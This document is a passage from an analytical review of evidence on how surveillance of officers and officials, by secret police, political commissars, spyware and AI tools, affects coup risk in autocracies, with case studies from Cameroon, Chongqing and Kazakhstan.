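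These results do not directly contradict Eschenauer-Engler's, because a government can publish reliable inflation figures while censoring its newspapers. The outcomes differ too, since Hollyer and colleagues count only successful removals and do not separate the two kinds of coup. State competence could explain both sets of results. Hollyer and colleagues control for income to reduce this problem and describe their finding as an association.

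Neither study shows whether its result holds in single-party regimes. Hollyer and colleagues find that party-based regimes have fewer coups than military ones, but the advantage disappears as a leader approaches 15 years in power. They suspect that their data miss much of the infighting in such regimes.

Their index also covers only what the public can learn, not what politburo members know about their leader. Boix and Svolik (2013) link openness within the leadership to fewer coups as well, and a party leader could maintain that openness while completely censoring the press.

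## Surveillance of officers and officials

Rulers who cannot stop their colleagues from communicating can still try to monitor them. The best evidence that this prevents coups comes from the period when rulers relied on informers and phone taps, and coups were common enough to study. It suggests that secret police roughly halved the risk of a coup attempt. There is much less evidence on digital surveillance of elites, and the most direct study's result is hard to interpret.

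### Stopping a plot before it starts

Coup plotters have to recruit one another before they can move troops. Choulis (2021), in *The Shield & Sword of the State*, argues that a ruler's defences work at different stages. A presidential guard or militia makes a coup harder to carry out, because the plotters would have to fight it, but it cannot spy on the whole state. Secret police act earlier, during the planning. Their informers and phone taps make recruitment easier to detect, and officers who fear interrogation are less willing to listen to a conspirator.

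Bulgaria's secret police intercepted the communications of senior officers plotting against Todor Zhivkov in 1965 and arrested them before they could act. In Greece in 1973, informers exposed a plot against the junta by middle-ranking naval officers. In 1996, Saddam Hussein's agents infiltrated a CIA-backed conspiracy and learned its plans from a captured satellite communications unit.

Informers make it harder to recruit plotters. Choulis cites an estimate that one in three servicemen in some branches of the Soviet army informed for the KGB. A plotter who approached five of them at random would have a (2/3)⁵, or 13 percent, chance of avoiding every informer. If only one in 20 informed, the chance would be 77 percent. Real plotters do better because they approach people they trust, but they cannot be sure which of their friends are informers, so a network can deter plots even if it is smaller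 than officers believe.

Rival armed units seem to be a weaker deterrent. Choulis finds no link between the number of such units and coup attempts, but finds that creating a new unit makes the odds of an attempt about 3.6 times as high. The regular army may see the new unit as a threat, as in Ghana in 1966, when officers overthrew Kwame Nkrumah after he tried to build up loyal forces outside their control. Erica De Bruin, whose data Choulis uses for this test, finds that rival units instead help rulers by making coups less likely to succeed.

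### Secret police and coup attempts, 1950–2010

Choulis listed secret police agencies, counting only those that operated in secret and answered directly to the regime's leadership, and compared the list with Powell and Thyne's coup data. The data cover 4,412 autocratic country-years, 270 of which had a coup attempt. Secret police existed at some point in 55 of the 117 autocracies, and in about a third of the country-years. With that split, a study would need about 73 events to have a good chance of detecting a halving of coup risk, so 270 is more than enough.

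In the main models, secret police are associated with a 2.7 to 4.4 percentage point lower yearly risk of a coup attempt, compared with an average risk of 6.1 percent. The margins of error are wide, and for the smallest estimate the true reduction could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4.8 points. The table shows the main results as changes in the odds of an attempt, which are close to changes in the risk when events are rare.

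| Comparison | Country-years | Change in odds | Significant at 5 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, controlling only for time since the last coup | 4,386 | −57% | Yes |
| Pooled, adding the economy, army and unrest | 2,481 | −57% | Yes |
| Pooled, also adding rival armed units | 2,016 | −46% | Yes |
| Within-country, controlling only for time since the last coup | 996 | −49% | Yes |
| Within-country, adding the economy | 969 | −51% | Yes |
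| Within-country, adding the economy and military spending | 420 | −17% | No |

The effect does not persist in the model in the last row, although Choulis writes in the main text that it persists in all the robustness checks. That model has so few observations that its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a two-thirds cut in the odds to a doubling, so it does little to contradict the other two within-country estimates, which are close to the pooled ones. Overall, this evidence is better than any from studies of digital repression and regime collapse.

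The within-country models still do not isolate the effect of surveillance, because they compare different regimes in the same country, and a new regime may change much more than its secret police. For example, Choulis's list dates Syria's agency to 1969, and Hafez al-Asad took power a year later, after two decades of frequent coups. Asad also gave key commands to relatives and fellow Alawites. We cannot tell from the models how much of his security came from the agency and how much from these appointments.

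Coups can also affect secret police, because new leaders often abolish an agency that served their predecessor. Choulis finds evidence of this, and a model that allows for it still puts the risk of an attempt 4.6 points lower where secret police exist. Another model is less convincing because it relies on the time since the last coup to predict whether a country has secret police. That variable should have no direct effect on coups, but the main models show that it strongly predicts them.

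Secret police also reduce protest, which could explain some of the fall in coup attempts but is unlikely to be the main reason. Adding unrest and army size to the model leaves the estimate almost unchanged, which fits the idea that secret police deter plotters directly.

Once a coup attempt begins, secret police appear to make no difference to its success, which is plausible because by then they have already failed to stop the plot. The estimate is too imprecise, however, to rule out a moderate effect. Choulis also does not find that successes make up a larger share of recorded attempts where secret police exist, as they would if these regimes hid many failed coups.

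In the Middle East and North Africa, secret police are associated with fewer coup attempts by junior officers but have no clear link with attempts by senior officers. This is the only region for which Choulis could separate attempts by rank. The difference between the two estimates is about 2.2 times its standard error in the simplest models but falls to 1.2 times when controls are added, so it could be due to chance.

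If the difference is real, it counts against the expectation that surveillance mainly prevents leader-reshuffling coups. Seniority may protect the organisers of such coups. A chief of staff has official reasons to meet other generals every day, and an informer takes a greater risk by accusing him than by accusing a captain. Zimbabwe had a secret police agency throughout Mugabe's rule, according to Choulis's list, but the commander of the armed forces still removed him.

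The results also provide little evidence about China and Vietnam. Neither country can contribute to a within-country estimate, Vietnam because it had secret police throughout the period and China because it had no coup attempt. The list dates China's secret police only from 1983, although Choulis describes the army handing domestic security to the secret police much earlier. The odds of a coup attempt were roughly half as high in single-party regimes as in personalist ones, even after accounting for secret police. Choulis does not report whether secret police were more or less effective in single-party regimes.

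### Political officers

Communist parties developed the practice of placing loyal political officers, or commissars, in ordinary military units to look for disloyalty and report it, often through the party. Matthews (2022), in *Don’t turn around, der Kommissar’s in town*, studied such systems in dictatorships from 1950 to 2010, including some that were not communist. He found strong evidence that political officers prevent coup attempts, but not that they help defeat attempts already under way. They are scattered across many units and cannot fight as a force, so they are isolated if a plot takes them by surprise.

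His opening example is Mozambique, which had a failed coup in 1975, the year of its independence, and introduced political officers in 1978. It then went more than 40 years without another attempt, despite a long civil war. The ruling party, FRELIMO, may have kept the army loyal in other ways, so the case illustrates the argument without proving it.

Matthews and Choulis reach the same conclusion about planning and execution, but their studies do not independently confirm each other because they cover the same six decades and must include many of the same coups. Some regimes, such as the Soviet Union, also had both secret police and political officers, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

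In a single-party regime, political officers who report on military officers through the party keep its other leaders informed, which gives those leaders some protection against a ruler who invents plots. A digital system that monitored the same military officers but sent its results only to the ruler's office would remove that protection.

### When surveillance leads to purges

Surveillance may prevent one coup but provoke another if the ruler uses it to purge his colleagues. *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies* (Bove and Rivera, 2015) covers 114 autocracies between 1950 and 2004, with 134 successful coups. Purges were associated with a higher risk of a coup, which increased with the number of purges. Bove and Rivera argue that violence against insiders makes the survivors fear for their own safety, especially when the violence seems unfair or unpredictable.

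Bove and Rivera's measure of purges is weak. It is based on *New York Times* reports and counts the jailing or execution of opponents "within the ranks of the regime or the opposition", so a round-up of dissidents could count as a purge. A ruler may also purge the army because he has noticed a real conspiracy, in which case the conspiracy causes both the purge and the coup. Bove and Rivera partly address this by using purges from earlier years. Purges two or three years earlier were significantly associated with coups, while the association for purges one year earlier fell just short of significance. A plot already under way is unlikely to explain a delay of that length, but years of unrest in the army could still explain both the purge and the coup.

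They also find that the risk of a coup was almost seven times as high in autocracies without an elected legislature as in those with one. In their account, a legislature gives elites a place to bargain and lets the ruler learn who is unhappy before they conspire. Surveillance can provide the same information, but it gives the people being watched nothing in return. Still, 18 percent of the coups happened where there was an elected legislature and no purge. Repression of the general public was not significantly associated with coups.

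Better surveillance could make purges more selective and therefore less frightening to loyal officers. But plotters are rare, which makes false accusations hard to avoid. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that any predictive system needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A low threshold harms innocent people and causes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats.

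Suppose that 10 of 1,000 senior officers are plotting. A system that detects nine of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the loyal officers will produce 9 correct accusations and about 50 false ones. If the ruler removes everyone flagged, about 85 percent of the officers removed will be innocent, and their friends will know they were. A stricter setting might wrongly flag only 1 percent of loyal officers, or about ten people, but miss five of the plotters. Investigators can check each case before the ruler acts, but he needs investigators he trusts.

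### Cameroon

Cameroon has many of the conditions that usually go with coups. It is an autocracy, it had violent mass protests in the early 1990s, and it has fought a separatist war for years. Yet President Paul Biya has ruled since 1982 and has faced only one coup attempt, which failed in April 1984. In *La surveillance*, Dongmo (2025) concludes that the decisive explanation for this is surveillance of the army and of politicians who might give it a reason to intervene.

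Much of the detail comes from the recollections of Jean Fochivé, who ran the political police under Biya and his predecessor, Ahmadou Ahidjo. Fochivé said his service had a special office for watching officers and surrounded them with loyal people who reported on their movements twice a day. Biya dismissed him after the 1984 coup attempt but brought him back during the protests of the early 1990s. According to Fochivé, Biya worried that soldiers were "taking liberties", and Fochivé paid more attention to the army than to the crowds, putting every senior officer under close surveillance.

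Dongmo reports that the intelligence services now use Israeli spyware that can break into phones and read encrypted data, along with modern equipment for intercepting communications. Two agencies do overlapping work and report separately to the presidency every day, so each can check on the other. The heads of the main intelligence service have been four police officers, a gendarme and a diplomat. Dongmo sees this as a way to avoid having soldiers investigate their comrades.

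The Cameroonian case is valuable because it describes surveillance of the elite directly, which the cross-national measures of digital repression do not. It is much weaker as evidence of cause and effect. A secret police chief has reason to exaggerate his own importance, and his service existed in 1984 but did not stop members of the Republican Guard from attempting a coup. Biya has also protected himself with military privileges, appointments from his own region and an elite battalion that reports directly to him, and Dongmo accepts that these measures work together with surveillance.

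A comparison with Gabon makes the role of technology look less certain. Dongmo cites a journalistic investigation in which both countries are suspected of buying mass-surveillance software from the same company, Altrnativ. In Gabon, the head of the presidential guard overthrew Ali Bongo in 2023. The purchase is not proven in either country, and Gabon's government may never have used such software on its own officers. If Gabon did buy it, the coup shows that buying surveillance technology does not guarantee a ruler's safety.

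### AI surveillance and the ruling elite

The most direct study of AI is a conference paper by Martínez Pérez, which compares 65 autocracies from 2000 to 2023. He argues that rulers once needed parties and legislatures to find out what their allies were doing, but AI surveillance gives them this information directly. In his account, allies who know that the ruler is watching talk less to each other and hide their opinions, so they can no longer bargain as a group and the ruler can rely on fewer of them.

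The models compare each regime with itself and remove changes that affected all regimes in the same year. After governments adopted AI surveillance, Martínez Pérez finds:

- greater cohesion among the elite
- more personalisation
- a smaller ruling coalition
- stronger local branches of the ruling party
- fewer seats for opposition parties

Only abstracts of the paper are public, because the conference organisers restrict the full text to participants. The abstracts give the direction of each result but not its size or margin of error. The April version refers to personalisation of power, but in the September version Martínez Pérez refers instead to "personalistic legitimation", which is how far a regime justifies its rule by the leader's personal qualities. This is weaker evidence that power has shifted, because a government can glorify a leader whose colleagues still constrain him.

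A more basic problem is that the surveillance measure, Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, has only one entry per country, so it cannot by itself support a comparison over time. Martínez Pérez must have worked out when each government adopted the technology, perhaps from the dates of the index's sources, but neither abstract explains how.

Those dates would be a poor guide, because a government may have bought a system years before a journalist reported it. Researchers could also compare the 2022 edition with an earlier one, the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, which covers 176 countries. That would give only two points in time, and a new entry could be either a new purchase or an old one that the compilers had since found out about.

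The measure of cohesion is also badly suited to tracking change, because V-Party has ratings only for election years. If a regime held elections in 2016 and 2021 and installed facial recognition in 2018, the next rating would come three years after the installation, when many other things had also changed. V-Party's first release ended in 2019, so unless Martínez Pérez had newer ratings, the regime would have no rating after it adopted the technology.

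### Unity or silence

Even if the dates were exact, greater cohesion would not show that the elite had become more loyal. *The Study of Intraparty Frictions* distinguishes party members' differing preferences from the disagreements they express and the conflicts that may follow. V-Party's experts can rate only expressed disagreement. Surveillance discourages people from expressing disagreement but does not necessarily change what they want.

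Suppose 30 of a central committee's 100 members want a new leader and 20 of them show it openly. After the ruler installs a surveillance system, the number who want him gone rises to 40, but only two dare to show it. Experts would report that visible opposition had fallen from 20 percent to 2 percent, and the party's cohesion score would rise, even though real opposition had grown by a third.

Martínez Pérez argues that surveillance leads members of the elite to engage in preference falsification, publicly expressing views they do not hold. If he is right, cohesion scores should rise after a government adopts AI surveillance even if nobody has become more loyal. His finding supports the claim that surveillance makes elites quieter, but it cannot show whether they are less likely to support a coup.

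Researchers have long known about this problem. ICPP's *Coherence and its indicator variables*, which describes an older dataset on political parties, explains that the project did not try to measure agreement in members' attitudes, partly because library research was unlikely to reveal it, and instead used a broader concept that also included behaviour. But behaviour can mislead too in a frightened elite, because people vote for motions they oppose and applaud speeches they dislike.

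A ruling party can look much more united than it is, as Romania's did in 1989. The country's secret police, the Securitate, had about 450,000 informers by then, according to a figure that Choulis cites. That November, a party congress unanimously re-elected Ceauşescu, and an expert rating the party's unity that autumn would probably have given it a very high score. Ceauşescu fell a month later, and several senior communists joined the new government.

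The ruler can make the same mistake as the experts. Bove and Rivera quote the economist Ronald Wintrobe's argument that the more a regime stifles criticism, the less its ruler knows about how much support he has. Spyware might give him that information by capturing private conversations, but only until officers learn to leave their phones outside the room. After that, he intercepts loyal messages from people who know he is reading them, so the messages are poor evidence of support.

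### Cohesion now and coups later

Cohesion and a shrinking coalition could have opposite effects on coup risk. Suppose that the risk depends on two things:

yearly risk of a coup attempt = chance that a plot begins × chance that it escapes detection

Members of an elite who are afraid to talk will find it harder to keep a plot secret, which reduces the second number. A smaller coalition may increase the first number. People who have lost their posts also lose income and protection, and those who remain can see that the ruler no longer needs them. The figures in the table are invented, but they start from a risk close to the historical average in Choulis's data.

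| Situation | A plot begins | It escapes detection | Yearly risk of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surveillance | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Surveillance begins | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| The coalition shrinks, and those pushed out keep their links to troops | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| The surveillance then fails | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| The coalition shrinks, and those pushed out lose all influence | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

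In the third row, the new grievances have cancelled out the benefit of surveillance, although the elite may still look united. The ruler now depends more on the system than when he installed it. If it breaks down or its operators stop reporting to him, the risk is twice what it was at the start. In the last row, he is much safer because the people with reasons to act no longer have the means.

Which of these outcomes is more likely depends mainly on whether dismissed officers and officials still have followers in the army. Martínez Pérez does not measure coups, so his results are compatible with both. The kind of coup could also change, because a smaller inner circle has fewer people who could replace the leader and keep the regime, but leaves more outsiders who would gain from overthrowing it.

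The purges in China's Central Military Commission are an unusually clear case of a single-party regime's ruling coalition shrinking. No public evidence shows whether digital surveillance helped Xi remove commission members, or whether the officers who kept their posts are loyal or staying silent.

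## Surveillance tools in the hands of rival factions

Surveillance protects a ruler from his colleagues only as long as he controls it. In a paper for the Midwest Political Science Association's 2026 conference, Sam Handlin, a political scientist at Swarthmore College, argues that digital surveillance is more powerful than older methods but that control of it is more widely spread, so it lowers the risk of a coup while worsening conflict between factions. Only a three-sentence abstract is public, and it mentions no countries, data or estimates, so for now the argument is a hypothesis.

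The two effects can occur together. Suppose that several security agencies can all tap phones, and that each has a 30 percent chance of discovering a plot inside any other agency. If they search independently, the chance that at least one of them discovers a given agency's plot is:

chance of discovery = 1 − 0.7^(number of agencies − 1)

| Agencies with the tools | Ways for one agency to spy on another | Chance that the ruler hears of a plot | The same, if agencies report only half of what they find |
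|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 6 | 51% | 28% |
| 5 | 20 | 76% | 48% |

With five agencies, most plots fail, but each agency can spy on the other four, which makes 20 possible spying relationships. Mutual spying could also frighten agencies into plotting. Even so, the number of plots would have to almost triple between the second row and the last before more of them escaped discovery. In the last column, where an agency that uncovers a plot may instead blackmail the plotters or join them, a rise of only about 60 percent would be enough.

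In earlier research, Frantz and colleagues stress that a digital system needs far fewer staff than the Stasi did, which seems to suggest that fewer people control the tools. But needing fewer staff also makes the system cheap enough for more organisations to own, including a city's police.

Handlin's prediction of more factional conflict is harder to reconcile with Martínez Pérez's finding that elites become more cohesive after a government adopts AI surveillance. Martínez Pérez assumes that information flows to the ruler, whereas Handlin assumes that several people receive it. The cohesion scores cannot settle the disagreement because they miss hidden conflict, such as between two ministers who applaud each other in public but record each other in private.

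Surveillance systems can also outlast the ruler who built them. In Venezuela, US forces removed Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, and Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. According to DFRLab's *Watch the Watchers* (2026), the Maduro government's surveillance tools, including phone interception and video monitoring, remained fully operational under her. A successful coup plotter could expect to inherit the same kind of equipment, although Maduro was removed by foreign intervention.

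### One agency or several

A ruler can partly choose how many agencies hold the tools, and he faces the coercive dilemma that Greitens describes, a choice between rival agencies and a single one. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos had at least five security bodies and no authority that coordinated them. Chile's military regime started with competing services but put a single agency in charge in 1977.

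Competing agencies have reasons to report on each other instead of on the opposition. Rulers may therefore knowingly accept some of the factional conflict that Handlin predicts in exchange for protection against coups.

Greitens's main cases predate the digital era, but her argument extends easily to databases. If a ruler combines phone, bank and travel records in one system, he can find dissidents faster, but whoever runs the system can also look up every general. If he splits the records among rival agencies, no agency has a complete view of the generals or of dissidents.

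*Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues 2019) contains four scholars' reviews of her book and her reply. In it, Risa Brooks doubts that the choice is so stark. Hosni Mubarak prevented a coup in Egypt for three decades through what Brooks calls a "grand bargain" with the army. Some communist governments in Eastern Europe had centralised security forces but prevented coups by having party officials monitor those forces closely and by making the army more professional.

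Brooks also sees a risk of circular reasoning. If a ruler's controls work so well that he no longer feels threatened by a coup, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the ruler built a unified agency because he faced no threat.

This objection matters most for China and Vietnam. Greitens concedes that some communist regimes ran unified agencies safely because the party had penetrated them. But she thinks rulers usually use party control or payoffs alongside rival agencies rather than in place of them. She calls this an intuition because the cross-national data needed to test it do not exist.

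Joseph Wright, another reviewer, objects that the theory gives security agencies no power to fight back. A ruler who fears a coup may not dare to reorganise them, because doing so could provoke one. He would do better to act when the risk is low. Wright points out that Marcos began changing his security forces before April 1972, when he wrote the diary entry that Greitens uses as evidence of his fear.

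Greitens replies that reorganisation is easiest in roughly the first three years after a ruler takes power. Later, the agencies are strong enough to defend their position. If she is right, a ruler who buys spyware after 20 years in office has to give it to an agency that he can no longer easily break up.

Her evidence is a limited guide to coups. She set out to explain violence against civilians, not how long regimes last, so her book does not test whether rival agencies prevent coups. Of the seven regimes it covers, all but Saddam Hussein's ended peacefully and gave way to fairly stable democracies. Wright also questions how she classifies her evidence, since she treats South Korea's seven intelligence agencies under Park Chung-hee as a sign of inclusiveness but Marcos's multiple agencies as a sign of fragmentation.

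North Korea shows how hard it is for outsiders to apply the theory. Kim Jong Un reportedly oversaw more than 300 executions in the years after he took power in 2011, mostly of senior officials. Van Jackson, also writing in the roundtable, suggests that Kim may be unifying his security forces, which would make him more vulnerable to a coup. But Jackson accepts that the killings could be an attempt to create competing camps, which would make Kim less vulnerable.

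### Wiretaps in Chongqing

The best-documented case of digital surveillance within a single-party elite comes from Chongqing, a large city in south-western China. Bo Xilai, the city's party chief, wanted a place in the national leadership. With his police chief, Wang Lijun, he installed a system that monitored phones and the internet. The state paid for it, and its official purpose was to fight crime and maintain stability.

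In August 2011, China's leader, Hu Jintao, spoke by phone to an anti-corruption official who was visiting Chongqing. Special devices detected that someone was listening, and investigators traced the wiretap to local officials. Ansfield and Johnson (2012) pieced together this account in *Ousted Chinese Leader Is Said to Have Spied on Other Top Officials* from nearly a dozen people with party ties. Two journalists also told them that operatives had been caught intercepting a conversation between Hu's office and Wang's predecessor as police chief.

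The broader claim that Bo tried to tap almost every senior leader who visited has much weaker support. It comes from one political analyst, who was repeating what a colonel had told him. The analyst said Bo wanted to know exactly what the leaders thought of him, which suggests that Bo was seeking promotion. Nothing in the account indicates that he was planning to seize power by force.

The wiretaps did Bo more harm than good. Party investigators targeted Wang, who complained to the party's discipline commission that Bo had ordered wiretaps on central leaders. The commission declined to investigate Bo at the time. Bo then discovered that Wang had also been tapping him and his wife, Gu Kailai.

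Wang lost his police post in early February 2012 and fled to a US consulate. According to South China Morning Post's *The rise and fall of Chongqing police chief Wang Lijun*, he had also secretly recorded Gu describing how she poisoned the British businessman Neil Heywood, and prosecutors used the recording at her trial. The party removed and investigated Bo. Ansfield and Johnson's sources described the wiretapping as a compelling reason for Bo's fall, alongside the murder.

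The party's public account omitted the wiretapping of its leaders, and officials told the reporters that publicity would be too damaging. The closest thing to official confirmation is the verdict against Wang. According to Xinhua's *Wang Lijun sentenced to 15 years in jail* (2012), the court found that between January 2010 and February 2012 he had ordered "technical investigation measures" against many people without legal approval. That period includes the reported wiretap on Hu, but Xinhua's summary names none of the targets. Outsiders cannot check the findings, because the court's statements through Xinhua were the only available account of the trial, as Radio Free Asia's *Wang Gets 15 Years* (2012) notes.

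If the reporting is right, the case fits Handlin's argument well. A faction with its own surveillance system caused a serious conflict, but there was no coup attempt. The case also shows a weakness in the party control that Brooks describes. Chongqing's police answered to the local party, which Bo led, so party supervision put the system in his hands. The central leadership's own detection equipment protected it, as did senior officials' old habit of often sharing important information only in person or in writing because they distrusted phones.

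Zhou Yongkang, who ran China's domestic security apparatus until 2012, faced a similar allegation. The Diplomat (2015) reports that unnamed sources told Bloomberg he had used the position to spy on top leaders. The sources were familiar with the official investigation of Zhou, so they may have reflected the views of the people who defeated him. Official Chinese statements only hinted that he had plotted against Xi. Zhou had reportedly backed Bo as his successor, yet the analyst who spoke to Ansfield and Johnson named Zhou among the people whose phones Bo tried to tap, which suggests that political allies also had reason to watch each other.

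### Spyware and the security chief in Kazakhstan

In 2021, a leaked list of phone numbers suggested that someone in Kazakhstan had been using Pegasus to watch the country's elite. Reporters identified the owners of 92 of the nearly 2,000 numbers linked to Kazakhstan. These people included President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the prime minister, other senior officials, wealthy businessmen and members of the special services. OCCRP's *Trust No One* (2021) reports that the vast majority were known for their loyalty to the government and that relatively few were journalists or activists.

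The 92 names are less than 5 percent of the list, and reporters may find it easier to identify a minister's number than an unknown activist's. But the same investigation found many more journalists and activists in other countries, so Kazakhstan's pattern probably reflects a real difference.

A client had probably selected each number on the list as a possible target, but reporters had no forensic analysis of the Kazakh phones, so the evidence does not prove that anyone hacked them. A senior official in the presidential administration dismissed the list as a way to "sow the seeds of doubt among the elite". He had a motive to say so, but an official who learns that his number is on such a list may indeed start to distrust his colleagues, even if nobody read his messages.

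It is also unclear who was using the spyware. RFE/RL reports that rival states had apparently selected most of the political leaders on the worldwide list, but that in Kazakhstan the source may have been domestic. OCCRP considers the country's own security services the most likely culprit. A Kazakh journalist, Gulnara Bazhkenova, blamed Karim Masimov, the head of the National Security Committee (KNB), but offered no evidence. EurasiaNet points out that the alleged surveillance of Tokayev took place before he became president in 2019, and suggests that it may have been part of a vetting procedure. If so, this was ordinary surveillance by his predecessor, Nursultan Nazarbayev, who was still in charge, of his own elite, and no rival faction was involved.

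In January 2022, protests over fuel prices in Kazakhstan turned into violence in which 238 people died. Tokayev dismissed his security chief, Masimov, on 5 January, and the authorities arrested Masimov three days later. In April 2023, a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason, abuse of power and trying to seize power by force. Three of his former deputies also went to prison. The prosecutor general said the plotters had prepared the unrest throughout 2021, according to The Astana Times' *Former Security Chief Massimov Sentenced to 18 Years in Prison*.

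If that is true, the man responsible for detecting plots was organising one, which is the central danger of the rival-weapon route. But Reuters (2023) reports that the trial was closed and that the authorities have never said who was supposed to become president. Masimov's supporters call him a scapegoat, according to The Diplomat's *Karim Massimov, Former Kazakh Intelligence Chief, Sentenced to 18 Years* (2023). International IDEA's *Former security services chief sentenced to 18 years* (2023) notes suspicions of a political motive and says that his alleged role in the protests remains unclear.

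No public evidence connects the spyware to the alleged coup. Tokayev kept Masimov in his post for more than five months after the leak, although he dismissed the head of his own security detail within weeks. He may not have believed that Masimov was responsible, or he may have been too weak to remove him. The second explanation would fit Greitens's argument that established agencies are hard to reorganise, and the January crisis would then have given Tokayev the chance to remove Masimov.

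If the KNB did operate Pegasus, its chief, Masimov, would have learned a good deal about his rivals from the phones of ministers and businessmen, but Tokayev still used his authority to dismiss him. A surveillance chief is most dangerous to a ruler when other armed agencies will follow him or at least stay neutral.

### Why the known cases may be unusual

The Chinese and Kazakh cases make it very likely that people inside autocratic elites use digital surveillance against each other. The reporting on Chongqing is detailed, and the verdict against Wang partly supports it. The other evidence is weaker, since the claim about Zhou depends on unnamed sources and the Kazakh list records possible targets rather than confirmed hacks. None of the cases shows surveillance helping a faction carry out a successful coup.

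Bo, Wang, Zhou and Masimov all lost power, but their cases do not show that such surveillance usually backfires. Outsiders mostly learn about spying within an elite when someone gets caught or when the winners of a struggle want to discredit the losers. Suppose 100 security chiefs spy on their colleagues. Sixty use what they learn to win promotions, 30 gain nothing, and ten are caught and purged. If only the last group becomes known, spying will appear to end in a purge every time, when it does so one time in ten.

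The cases also cannot show how common the practice is, since they come from two countries chosen because something went wrong there. A researcher would need to know how many agencies and local governments in autocracies have such tools, including those that never used them against the elite, and nobody has published that count.

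## How far the evidence carries over to advanced AI

Almost all the evidence on surveillance and coups comes from before language models could read and summarise conversations. Choulis's data on secret police and Eschenauer-Engler's on censorship end in 2010, and Frantz and colleagues' data on digital repression end in 2017. Martínez Pérez's data run to 2023, but the index he uses mainly lists older kinds of AI, such as facial recognition. Newer systems could let a ruler monitor everything a small elite writes or says on the phone with far fewer staff, and a handful of people could control the whole system. Some of the older findings would probably still hold under those conditions, but others would offer no guidance.

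### Reading everything instead of a sample

Schneier's *AI and Spying* (2026) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which captures what they say. Computers made surveillance cheap, but spying stayed expensive. Even when a government has spyware on a phone, someone still has to sort through the conversations (Schneier 2023, *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*).

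Suppose 1,000 senior officers and officials each spend two hours a day on the phone. Listening to every call would take 2,000 hours a day, or 250 people working eight-hour shifts, and every listener would learn secrets about generals and ministers. In practice, a secret police chief had to pick a few targets and could pick the wrong ones.

Software removes most of this limit. According to MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026), AI agents could give an unskilled worker the abilities of a team of trained intelligence analysts. The two models in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reliably identified people's political alignment, even from discussions that were not explicitly political. Code words may not help plotters much. In The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, an executive at the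 Chinese company iFlytek says its police software can infer whether someone is indirectly discussing a crime. But this is a supplier's claim, and a general who chooses every word carefully reveals less than someone chatting online.

This change strengthens Choulis's finding that secret police stop coups at the planning stage, but only for conversations that pass through a device, whereas an informer can also hear what officers say over dinner. The table below shows the chance of discovering a plot that involves 20 incriminating conversations, if the authorities have a separate chance of noticing each one.

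| Method | All 20 by phone | Two by phone, 18 in person |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts hear 5 percent of calls and recognise every incriminating one | 64% | 10% |
| Software reads every call and recognises one incriminating call in ten | 88% | 19% |
| Software reads every call and recognises half of the incriminating ones | Over 99% | 75% |

Even fairly poor software that monitors every call detects plots better than good analysts who hear only a sample. But avoiding the phone helps plotters more than the switch from analysts to software hurts them. Senior Chinese officials already distrusted phones in Bo Xilai's time.

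Better hacking would make it harder for plotters to avoid compromised devices. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in an essay cited by The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world. A ruler with that ability could turn any phone or laptop in a room into a microphone, but plotters who had it could read the ruler's messages.

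### How governments use AI on officials today

China provides most of the public evidence. Yang (2026) reports in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* that the Communist Party's anti-corruption body, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, endorsed wider use of AI and big data in January 2026. Investigators had already used data analysis against Li Yong, a former general manager of a state oil company, comparing decades of his work records with his business and personal connections. He was sentenced to 14 years for bribery in 2025.

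Most of the known cases involve less senior people. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that software flagged several public tenders in Zhejiang province, and investigators found that a state asset administrator, Feng Jiang, had taken bribes from bidders. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* reports that the Chinese language model DeepSeek traced bribes through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, a job that would have taken three months by hand.

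Figures on accuracy are scarce and hard to compare. *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* (Cowhig 2026) translates a Chinese article about the city of Jingmen, where 43 data models flagged more than 3,900 suspicious entries and produced 85 leads, about one for every 46 flags. *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, an enthusiastic newsletter post by Xiong, says that 73 percent of 198,000 alerts in Zhejiang were verified. The two figures may count different things, since "verified" could mean only that the anomaly was real, not that anyone had done wrong.

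These systems look for stolen money rather than disloyalty, but Chinese officials may want them to do more. In *Empowering the High-Quality Development of Discipline Inspection and Supervision Work via Digitalization*, a June 2026 article in the official newspaper *Guangming Daily*, Gong calls for building the party's political requirements into the rules that algorithms use to screen data and issue warnings. Gong also wants the systems to combine financial, approval and personnel records, and warns of data leaks, biased algorithms and abuse of power.

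No public evidence shows a government using a language model to search its own elite for plotters. ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025) describes Chinese authorities using them mainly to censor and monitor the population. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) summarises a study of more than 300,000 procurement records, but the study covers Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, so it would probably have missed surveillance of leaders in Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party also has good reason to keep such surveillance secret, as it did with the wiretaps in Chongqing.

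A ruler can use anti-corruption tools for political ends without changing the software. When the authorities announced the investigation of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in January 2026, the army's newspaper accused them of weakening the party's control over the military but cited no specific financial wrongdoing, according to CECC's *China Monitor #3*. If many officials have taken bribes, a system that finds hidden payments gives the ruler grounds to remove almost anyone he distrusts. Purges would then be easier to carry out, so Bove and Rivera's finding that purges are associated with a higher risk of coups would matter more.

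### Fewer people who have to cooperate

Every analyst who handles files on the elite could warn one of the targets. If 100 analysts each have a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent, compared with only 5 percent for five analysts. However, each disloyal member matters more in a small surveillance staff.

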